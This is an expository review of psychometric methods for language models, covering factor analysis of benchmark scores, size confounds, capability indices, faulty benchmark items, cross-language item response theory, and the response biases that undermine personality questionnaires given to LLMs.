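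The Open LLM Leaderboard relies heavily on multiple-choice questions, so its general factor could reflect skill at that format. The results in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* make this less likely. The paper's ten benchmarks include tests of competition mathematics, programming, work with long documents and use of a computer's command line. Across 156 language models, a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance. Loadings on this factor range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

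| Study | Language models | Factors or components | Variance in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 3 factors | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 2 factors | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 3 components | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 1 factor | 75% |

These percentages don't show that the general pattern has grown stronger over time. The PCA figure includes variance specific to single benchmarks, whereas the 33% comes from a rotated solution that spreads the shared variance over three factors. Those factors correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so the general pattern is present in the earliest data too, but the rotation makes it harder to see.

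All four studies used total scores on tasks or benchmarks. Huang and Gu instead analysed single answers, from 5,055 language models on 858 questions in Metabench, a small selection of questions from six older benchmarks. They chose three factors because this structure stayed stable and easy to interpret when they split the data at random. Arithmetic word problems from GSM8K load mostly on the first factor, which they call quantitative reasoning. Common-sense questions from HellaSwag and WinoGrande load on the second, and the third consists largely of questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a language model repeats popular misconceptions.

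This is weaker evidence for three abilities than it may look, because a shared format or leaked questions could also give a single benchmark its own factor. The common-sense factor is the most persuasive of the three because it combines questions from two benchmarks. To show that resistance to misconceptions is an ability, researchers would need a second test of it, written by other people in another format, whose questions load on the same factor. Finding three factors also doesn't rule out a general one, because Huang and Gu used varimax, which splits up a general factor where possible.

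### Whether the leading factor is model size

In a group of children of mixed ages, vocabulary and running speed will correlate because both improve with age. A factor analysis could then find a "general ability" behind two otherwise unrelated skills. Kearns thinks something similar has happened with language models. Bigger models do better on most tests, so if a factor analysis leaves out size, the "capability" it finds is likely to be model size.

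Earlier results gave him reason to suspect this. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor has a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In those from Ilić and Gignac, size accounts for 25% of the variance in the general factor. The closest relationship is the one that Ruan and colleagues found between their first component and training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a language model. They write it as

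$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

where $S_m$ is the capability of language model $m$ and $C_m$ is its training compute. The other two terms, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, are the same for every member of a family $f$ but differ between families. Within a family, compute accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the first component. But two language models with equal compute can still have different capabilities if one developer uses better data or methods. The component therefore follows compute closely within a family without being the same thing.

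Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles in logic, counting, language and common sense. The scores came from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In an ordinary factor analysis, the leading factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in the models' scores on that factor.

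Kearns controlled for the size of the language models, as one would control for age in the children. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the total variance to 49%. Size therefore accounts for part of the general pattern, but most of the pattern remains after controlling for it.

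The correlations between tasks also suggest that the tasks have something in common besides model size. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in the task scores. If two tasks had only size in common, their correlation could be at most 0.52, even if size predicted both as well as it predicts the best-predicted task. The average correlation across all pairs was 0.64.

One weakness of these checks is that the number of parameters is a crude measure of training. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text, and from text of different quality, so a better measure might remove more of the correlation. But at some point, removing more of it stops being an objection to the general factor. Language models acquire their abilities through training, so we would expect a real ability to rise with it.

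### The structured capabilities model

Kearns does not propose to throw size away. In his structured capabilities model, size affects the capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores:

$$f_i = w \log n_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad z_i = \Lambda f_i + e_i$$

$n_i$ is the number of parameters in language model $i$, and $f_i$ contains its positions on five factors. The weights in $w$ set how strongly size affects each factor, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of each factor that size does not predict. The second equation is ordinary factor analysis. Before fitting it, Kearns transformed the task scores to allow for lucky guesses and to make the S-shaped relationship between capability and accuracy linear.

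The dominant factor disappeared, leaving two large factors with 41% and 36% of the shared variance and a third with 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion caused by size. But his new analysis added both the transformation and the size term to the ordinary one. He also fitted a version with the transformation alone, and its three largest factors have 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made very little difference.

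The three factors may reflect differences in task difficulty rather than three kinds of ability. The first loads on simple counting and parsing, and rises early as language models get bigger. The third loads on tasks that require tracking many steps, and is mostly present in the largest models. Tasks of similar difficulty can form their own factor because they separate the same range of models, with all weaker models failing and all stronger ones passing. The transformation should reduce this effect, but it relies on every question within a task being equally difficult, which is unlikely.

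Kearns compared his equations with an ordinary factor analysis of the same transformed scores. The ordinary version reproduced the correlations slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978, but his version did better on the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria. However, his version also uses the size of each language model. Its advantage on these criteria shows that size helps to predict scores, which was never in doubt, not that the general factor is spurious.

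The second comparison, with the PCA method of Ruan and colleagues, tested prediction. Kearns withheld one of the 19 tasks at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to learn how they relate to those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. As a baseline, he also made predictions from model size alone.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the top 20% |
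|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least 12 about 18% of the time. Kearns's own test of the difference in average error gives a p-value of 0.637, which is far from significant. About 70% of that difference comes from one task, Temporal Sequences, on which both methods did badly. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

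Predicting the withheld tasks from a language model's size alone gave three times the error of the structured model (bottom row of the table). If the estimated capabilities were only stand-ins for size, size should have predicted those tasks about as well. Kearns's results are therefore some of the better evidence that these factors carry information about language models beyond their size.

The thesis has other limits, several of which Kearns points out. All the tasks are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark. The data are observational, so they can't show that size or capability causes a score. The 4,395 language models include every entry with complete results. Ilić and Gignac removed about 85% of the entries on an earlier version of the leaderboard, largely because of redundancy. If the later version has a similar share of near-copies, the number of independent language models is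 far below 4,395.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

If one factor accounts for most of the variance, it is tempting to summarise each language model with one number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, does this with its Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the two-parameter equation from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

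$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \sigma\big(a_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the language model's capability, and $D_b$ and $a_b$ are the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination.

This makes it possible to compare language models that never took the same test. Suppose an old language model took an easy benchmark, a new one took a hard benchmark, and a middling one took both. The middling model's results link the two benchmarks, so the old and new models can be placed on the same scale. Developers usually stop running a benchmark once it becomes too easy, so without such links it would be hard to follow progress for more than a year or two.

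Epoch gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch AI (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 167 for OpenAI's latest flagship. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, so a model scoring 167 is not 11% more capable than one scoring 150. Differences are easier to interpret, because on any given benchmark a 17-point rise multiplies the predicted odds of success by the same amount anywhere on the scale.

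The equation assumes that a language model with a higher $C$ should do better on every benchmark, so it cannot represent specialists. Two language models with the same $C$ could have very different strengths, one in programming and the other in answering medical questions.

Some abilities may also fall largely outside the index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gave ten language models three tests adapted from ones psychologists use on people. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average and 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns. This would be expected if visual reasoning were a separate ability, but with so few language models it could easily be chance. The 95% interval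 is about −0.6 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.09, which is based on ten language models, and about 0.2 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.87, which is based on six.

A single number can also look more precise than the data allow. Huang and Gu calculated a range for the rank of each of their 5,055 language models, designed so that all the ranges would contain the true ranks at once in 95% of samples. For the top five on each factor, every range includes first place, and many cover dozens or hundreds of positions. The ranges are probably wider than they need to be, since in simulations they all contained the true ranks every time. Even so, 858 questions were not enough to establish which language model was best.

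### Where the scale runs out

A test can't measure ability far beyond its hardest items. The clearest current example is the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits an S-shaped curve to a language model's success rate as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This method is close to item response theory, except that it bases task difficulty on human working time instead of the language models' responses.

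The method works well when a language model passes the short tasks and fails the long ones. But if the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model passes 90% of them, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends on how quickly the odds of success fall from nine to one. If the odds halve each time the task doubles in length, the horizon is 144 hours. If they fall to a quarter, it is 48 hours. The set has no tasks long enough to show which is right.

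METR has roughly reached the limit of what its current tasks can measure. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, well within the range of its tasks. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, it could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR now describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. If a language model improved far beyond that level, METR could not tell by how much without longer tasks.

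### Whether the questions work as intended

Faulty questions tend to be concentrated among the hardest items, which matter most for comparing the best language models. If a question has the wrong answer key, or a programming problem has a test that rejects correct solutions, nearly every language model will fail it, so its estimated difficulty will be very high.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in February 2026. It examined the 138 problems that language models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might score only 84%. Epoch AI also issued a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

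Statistical checks can help auditors decide which questions to inspect, because a discrimination near zero can be a sign of a faulty question. But if every language model fails a question, auditors can't tell from the responses whether it is faulty or too hard, so someone has to read it and work out the answer.

A sound question may work differently after translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested this with two benchmarks that exist in several languages. They gave about 100 language models 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and gave about 100 models 400 general knowledge questions in each of seven. They then fitted item response models separately for each language to check whether the items kept their properties.

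Question difficulty was moderately consistent across languages. For the mathematics problems, difficulty estimates from the two-parameter equation had an average rank correlation of 0.48 between two languages. The estimates agreed more between related languages than between distant ones. Under a simpler equation with difficulty alone, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. The order of difficulty was also more consistent for science questions than for questions on business or the humanities.

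Discrimination hardly carried over between languages. The average rank correlation was about 0.10, so a problem that separates strong language models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all 11 languages at once, was 0.526 for difficulty and 0.185 for discrimination. Even unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give about 0.09.

Dhar and colleagues ran a split-half check and report strong agreement within each language, which suggests that much of the disagreement between languages is real and not the result of poor estimates from only 100 respondents.

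This matters when shortening a multilingual benchmark. A common method is to keep the questions that provide the most information, which favours those with high discrimination. Dhar and colleagues kept the top half of the questions and compared the resulting ranking of language models with the ranking from the full benchmark. On the general knowledge questions, for language models not used in the selection, choosing by difficulty alone gave a median correlation of 1.00. Adding discrimination reduced it to 0.83, and adding a guessing parameter reduced it further to 0.69. The equations with these extra parameters produced worse short tests even though they fitted the responses better within most sets of questions.

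Dhar and colleagues also traced the instability to particular questions. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors to align the English scale with each of the others, then checked which remaining questions had become harder or easier. Developers could improve a translated benchmark by removing or rewriting those questions. However, the anchor method can't detect a translation that makes every question slightly harder, because the anchors get harder too.

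## Evidence from questionnaires written for humans

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements such as "I worry about things", each rated on a scale that usually runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To give one to a language model, a researcher puts the instructions, the scale and a statement into a prompt and asks for a single number. Some researchers start a new conversation for every statement, while others put the whole questionnaire into one conversation. Researchers then average the answers for each trait, as psychologists do for people. Many studies use the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other questionnaires cover values, moral views and political attitudes.

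A language model will nearly always answer a questionnaire with numbers, but their average can be misleading, as Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg show in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than a sample of 365 people on "sadistic cruelty" and "entitlement rage". But the runs that scored higher on these dimensions also tended to score higher on honesty and humility, with correlations of about 0.4. Among the people, the same correlations were −0.33 and −0.37. The differences between GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs therefore probably didn't reflect sadism.

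Calling an average of questionnaire answers a trait implies that a latent variable makes the answers correlate. Factor analysis can test part of that claim. Statements about sociability should load on one factor and statements about worry on another. If they don't, the average still describes the answers, but there is no reason to expect it to predict answers to other statements.

### How a habit of agreeing creates a factor

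Answers can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, so psychologists include reverse-keyed statements, where agreement indicates less of the trait. In a neuroticism questionnaire, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, while "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more neuroticism. Before averaging, the analyst flips the answers to reverse-keyed statements, so that a 4 on a five-point scale becomes a 2.

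Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent $i$ to statement $j$, before any flipping, as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, and $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed statement and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement's content, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A change in the trait moves the answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while a change in the bias moves them in the same direction.

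Imagine three language models with exactly the same level of neuroticism, $\theta = 3$, and no noise. They differ only in bias.

| | A ($b = -1$) | B ($b = 0$) | C ($b = +1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I worry about things" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "I get stressed easily" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "I keep my cool" | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "I keep my cool", flipped | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A questionnaire with only the first two statements would give a perfect correlation between them and a single factor that explains all the variance. C would look the most neurotic of the three, although all three are equally neurotic. C's answer to the third statement reveals the mistake, because C agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool. If the three differed in neuroticism, with $\theta$ at 2, 3 and 4 and no bias, their flipped answers to "I keep my cool" would be 2, 3 and 4, in line with the other two rows.

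Adding a second reverse-keyed statement would balance the questionnaire, and all three language models would then correctly average 3. Of the six correlations between pairs of statements, two would be +1 and four would be −1, for an average of −1/3. In a longer balanced questionnaire, bias alone would give an average correlation close to zero. A factor analysis would still find a factor, but after flipping, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements would load on it with opposite signs.

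The same equation separates the two influences for each respondent. If $F$ and $R$ are a respondent's average answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements before flipping, the estimates are

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

For C, both averages are 4, so the estimated trait is 3 and the estimated bias is +1.

### Whether the human factors appear

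In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) looked for the Big Five in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 using the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 60 statements. Without further instructions, each model's answers varied too little for factor analysis, so the researchers had each model answer as 100 fictional people, described in short statements such as "I love to hike".

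In human data, the BFI-2 statements form five clear blocks, each loading on its own component. None of the three language models produced those blocks, whether the statements were presented one at a time or in a single conversation. The researchers then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which fixes in advance which statements may load on which factor and measures how well the result reproduces the data. The table gives the comparative fit index for three versions, with all the statements in one conversation. It also gives Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly the statements for a trait correlate with each other.

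| | Alpha | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three facets per trait | Fit, all five traits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The human data don't fit well either. Sühr and colleagues require a fit of 0.95, and the human figure for all five traits, which comes from a different questionnaire, is 0.71. With one factor per trait, the model fits GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, but the results differ when the model follows the questionnaire's design more closely. Splitting each trait into three facets (extraversion, for example, into sociability, assertiveness and energy level) improves the human fit to 0.90 but reduces GPT-4's to 0.55. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brings the human fit to an acceptable level or very near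 it. For the language models, the software could not find a solution with that factor.

The alphas alone would not have revealed the poor fit. All three are above the usual threshold of 0.7, and Llama 2 has the highest alpha but the worst fit for the five traits. Sühr and colleagues point out that alpha can't be read as a measure of reliability when the underlying factor model doesn't fit.

Peereboom and her co-authors ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly to collect about 400 varied responses from each, changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is. One of their questionnaires, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits with ten statements each. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The planned six-factor model had a mediocre fit of 0.75 for the 365 people. It produced impossible correlations, larger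 than 1, between factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4.

In an exploratory analysis, which lets every statement load on every factor, the first factor for both language models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed statements. These statements measure different traits and have little in common except their keying, so the factor looks more like a habit of answering than a trait.

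This study is weaker evidence about whether language models have traits. If GPT-4 has some fixed level of honesty, its 387 valid runs all share that level, and the differences between them are mostly chance, so factor analysis can't find traits in them. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which arises if a language model is more like one person than a whole population. They also put all the statements into one prompt, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Sühr and colleagues' personas have a different weakness, because they test how well a language model plays characters.

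Both teams wanted to test formally for measurement invariance, which means that statements relate to the trait in the same way in people and language models. Neither could, because the factor model must first fit each group separately. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that a lack of invariance would mean either that the questionnaire is flawed or that personality works differently in language models, if they have it at all. Factor analysis alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

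Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, avoided the problem of repeated runs by comparing 244 language models from 49 families. They first checked whether the statements in five Big Five questionnaires were suitable for describing a language model, and only statements adapted for language models passed. They then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

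Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The tuned versions shifted towards socially desirable traits. This shift could partly explain the merged traits, since a model that always gives the most flattering answer will look agreeable, conscientious, open and calm all at once. It could also explain the small differences between models if most developers train their models towards the same traits.

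Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They chose not to run a factor analysis, because it isn't clear what would count as a proper sample of language models. Instead, they measured how often an answer stayed the same when they changed the prompt. Rewording the statements made little difference for most language models, which were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options made a large difference, although a respondent with a settled view should give the same answer in either order. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism questionnaire.

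The relationships between the questionnaires looked better, with two correlations that match theory and human data. Language models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to have lower hostile sexism scores (−0.37). But with 17 language models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.8. A habit of answering that carries across questionnaires could also produce such correlations. The scores had at best a weak positive relationship with how the language models behaved on corresponding tasks.

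### Response bias across 56 language models

Meyer and colleagues used the equation from the three-model example to measure how much of the difference between language models comes from bias. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire with 300 statements, presenting each statement in a fresh conversation, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 were proprietary, including GPT-5.4 and three versions of Claude.

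Their main test uses the two averages $F$ and $R$. If the trait and the bias are independent, the equation implies

$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias across respondents and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" agree less with "I keep my cool", so the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive.

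For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among language models. For the other four traits, it was between −0.69 and −0.75 among people and between +0.61 and +0.81 among language models. When there are enough statements for noise to be negligible, the share of variance due to bias is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that share is 84% for language models and 9% for people. Across all five traits, it is 81–90% for language models and 9–16% for people.

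Some obvious explanations don't fit the results. The correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five language models that gave the same number to every statement. Language models sometimes misread negation, which is common in reverse-keyed statements, but leaving out the statements with negation barely changes the results. Larger open models had only slightly less bias, and the relationship with size was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones but still more than the average person.

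The researchers then added 24 measures of risk preference, including behavioural tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. A lottery task has the same problem as a questionnaire. If the risky lottery is always option B, a language model that favours the letter B will appear to prefer risk. The equivalent of reverse-keying is to label the risky lottery A in some choices.

Across all 29 measures, the language models seemed less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose. That share had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation among items, compared with −0.41 for people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the language models' answers had an average correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a well-measured trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha reached −0.52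 on one task. This is what the three-model example predicts for pure bias.

A researcher could therefore change a language model's apparent personality by choosing different statements. Meyer and colleagues calculated one profile for each language model from forward-keyed items and another from reverse-keyed items. The two profiles differed more for every language model than for the average person, and they differed substantially even for the leading models. The gap was larger for risk than for personality, perhaps because training data contains more material about personality tests.

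Sühr and colleagues had found a tendency to agree in all three of their language models. On their measure, which equals $2b$ in the equation above, GPT-4 scored 0.6 and both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, while the average for about a million people was close to zero. But in the larger set of 56, some language models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so the bias isn't simply eagerness to please. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes it. They found that each language model's bias is fairly stable within one type of measure and less so across types, which means it isn't just noise. It would count as a latent variable, but a different one from the one named on the questionnaire.

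Meyer and colleagues' result is mainly about differences between language models. If training had made all 56 models equally and highly agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to those differences, and bias would account for nearly all of them even if it were small. The estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale, which doesn't suggest strong shared traits. But a language model that ignores the content of the statements automatically gets a midpoint estimate, so the clustering could also mean that the questionnaire failed to measure the traits. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions.

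### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, values, emotion regulation and well-being, sending each statement in a separate request. They then looked for patterns in the differences between models that held across all the questionnaires.

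For each questionnaire, the researchers extracted the first factor or principal component and scored every language model on it. This score captures the main way the models differed on that questionnaire, rather than one of the questionnaire's own traits. The researchers then applied PCA to the table of scores, which had 50 rows and 45 columns.

The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in this table, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. In a table of random numbers of the same size, the first would account for only about 8%, so chance can't explain the result. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 in absolute value. The largest of these values were for questionnaires about empathy (0.946), mindfulness (0.938) and difficulty in regulating emotions (0.930). The 47.1% is a share of the differences between language models,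 whereas the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found is the share of all the variation in scores that those differences make up, so the two figures are compatible.

The researchers call it the "Pinocchio dimension", after the puppet who wants to be a real boy. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, and Command-R7B had the highest, 8.05. Models from the same company sometimes had very different scores. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, well above GPT-5.4-Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

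To interpret the component, the researchers first looked at the wording of the statements. Statements that correlated positively with the component tended to use words related to dizziness, nausea, trembling, sadness and grief. Those at the other end tended to use words about organisations and hospitality, such as "membership" and "catering". This suggested that high-scoring language models are more willing to describe themselves as having feelings and bodily sensations. But wording explained only about 7% of the variation among statements, so it was weak evidence.

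The second test compared the original prompt, which did not specify who was answering, with a human-simulation prompt, under which the language model had to answer as a typical person and not as an AI. If the component reflects disagreement over whether to claim human experiences, that disagreement should shrink when every language model is describing a human. For each statement, the researchers divided the variance of the answers under the original prompt by the variance under the human-simulation prompt. The statements with the highest ratios included ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and appearance.

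They then calculated a new score for each language model from its answers to the original prompt. The score used only the statements on which disagreement shrank, and gave more weight to those on which it shrank most. Its correlation with the component was 0.864.

That correlation is less decisive than it looks because both scores come from the same answers. The component accounts for nearly half of the variance in the questionnaire scores, so many broad averages of the answers would correlate with it. All the weights in the new score are positive, so a general habit of choosing high numbers could also raise the score. A more direct test is whether statements with higher ratios lost more of their loading under the human-simulation prompt. They did, but the correlation was only −0.149.

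In the third test, three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 statements on six properties, including how much a statement attributes an inner life to the person who agrees with it and how socially desirable it is to agree. The researchers could compare these ratings with the statements' correlations with the component for 289 of the statements. Statements about inner life had more positive correlations, and socially desirable statements had more negative ones. With all six ratings in one regression, the standardised coefficients were 0.233 for inner life (95% interval 0.054 to 0.413) and −0.406 for social desirability (−0.653 to −0.159). The intervals for the other four properties included zero.

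Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly statements correlate with the component. This doesn't mean that they explain 22.1% of the differences between language models. Some of the remaining variation among statements may be noise. The interns also disagreed widely when rating how much a statement depends on living in the human world, so the ratings can't rule out that the inner-life result partly reflects statements that presuppose a human life, such as having friends at work.

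Scores on the component may partly reflect how willing language models are to claim inner experience, and partly how strongly they prefer answers that make the respondent look good, with low scorers preferring them more. Plisiecki and colleagues think both play a part. They suggest that companies train language models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human, and that both would lower scores. But scores differ greatly between models from the same company, which makes it doubtful that developers are aiming for a particular position on this component.

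The response bias that Meyer and colleagues found may also play a part. A tendency to choose high numbers would raise a language model's answers to many kinds of statements. It can't be the whole explanation, because some statements about loneliness and impulsivity correlate negatively with the component, while some about emotional overwhelm correlate positively. Pairs of statements with opposite meanings would help separate the explanations. A language model that claims an inner life should agree that it feels things deeply and disagree that it rarely feels anything, whereas one that tends to choose high numbers would agree with both.

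None of these readings shows that any language model has experiences. The component measures which statements a language model endorses, and training can change that without changing whether the statements are true. A language model learns from text by people who do feel dizzy or sad, so it could answer as they would without feeling anything. A developer could also train it to deny having feelings whether or not it has them. The social desirability reading is about how an answer looks, which has even less to do with whether it is true. The researchers say that their results do not establish experience and warn against taking a high score as a sign of consciousness.

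### The case for adapted and new questionnaires

One defence of questionnaires is that a score can be useful without a demonstrated factor structure. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the factors need not be checked if the scores are reliable, relate to other tests as expected and predict relevant behaviour. It also reports stronger signs of a sensible factor structure in larger and instruction-tuned models. Prediction would justify using a score in practice, even if nobody knew what it measured. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examine when and why self-reports predict behaviour in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

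However, the 2023 paper created its sample by adding varied descriptions of people, or personas, to the prompts, so its results may depend on the choice of personas. A language model told to be outgoing can give outgoing answers on several tests, which shows that it follows the description consistently, but not that the tests reveal anything about the model without a persona.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) makes the more modest claim that questionnaire answers form a signature that helps distinguish one language model from another. It does not interpret the answers as personality. Repeated tests in several languages found stable patterns specific to each model, although models were harder to identify across languages than within one. These results are compatible with the findings of Meyer and colleagues, because a stable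 response bias would be part of such a signature. Someone checking whether a service has quietly switched models could use the signature without knowing what causes it.

Others would keep the human traits but change the statements. "I like to go to parties" makes little sense for a language model, and the adapted statements that Zierahn and colleagues assessed suited one better. But the four traits still merged, so better wording doesn't seem to be enough to recover the Big Five. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), the same researchers argue that the problem goes beyond wording, because answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

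New statements would also help when a test has leaked into the training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that most of the language models it tested were familiar with widely used questionnaires, including a version of the Big Five and a test of "dark" traits. The study looked for memorised statements, knowledge of the scoring rules and an ability to aim for a particular score. A model with that ability could produce a flattering profile without having the traits. But familiarity can't explain all the failures. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale was published after the training cutoffs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the two models' answers to it were even less suitable for factor analysis than their answers to the HEXACO-60.

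Balancing the keying is the most direct remedy for response bias, but writing good reverse-keyed statements takes work. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale for half of the statements, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree", might be enough. Nobody has tested this yet. Meyer and colleagues did try reversing the scale for every statement, but that didn't help. In the three-model example, C would still give every statement a 4, which the analyst would now read as mild disagreement, so the answers would be just as consistent as before.

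The most ambitious proposal is to stop looking for human traits and build questionnaires around the ways language models differ. The five-factor questionnaire tested on 25 language models is an early example. Its factors are responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. They reappear when the researchers split the data in half, and none correlates above 0.50 in absolute value with the models' Big Five scores. This is a better starting point than a human questionnaire because it doesn't assume that language models vary along the same lines as people. But a response bias would also reappear in both halves, so a new questionnaire needs balanced keying as much as a human one does.

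## Evidence from records of agents at work

Even a questionnaire written for language models records only what a model reports about itself. Researchers can also study what a model does as an agent, using tools such as a command line or a web browser to complete a task in repeated steps. At each step, it can reason about the last result, write a message and call a tool. Its scaffold, or harness, supplies the tools and returns the results. The saved record of one attempt at a task is called a run.

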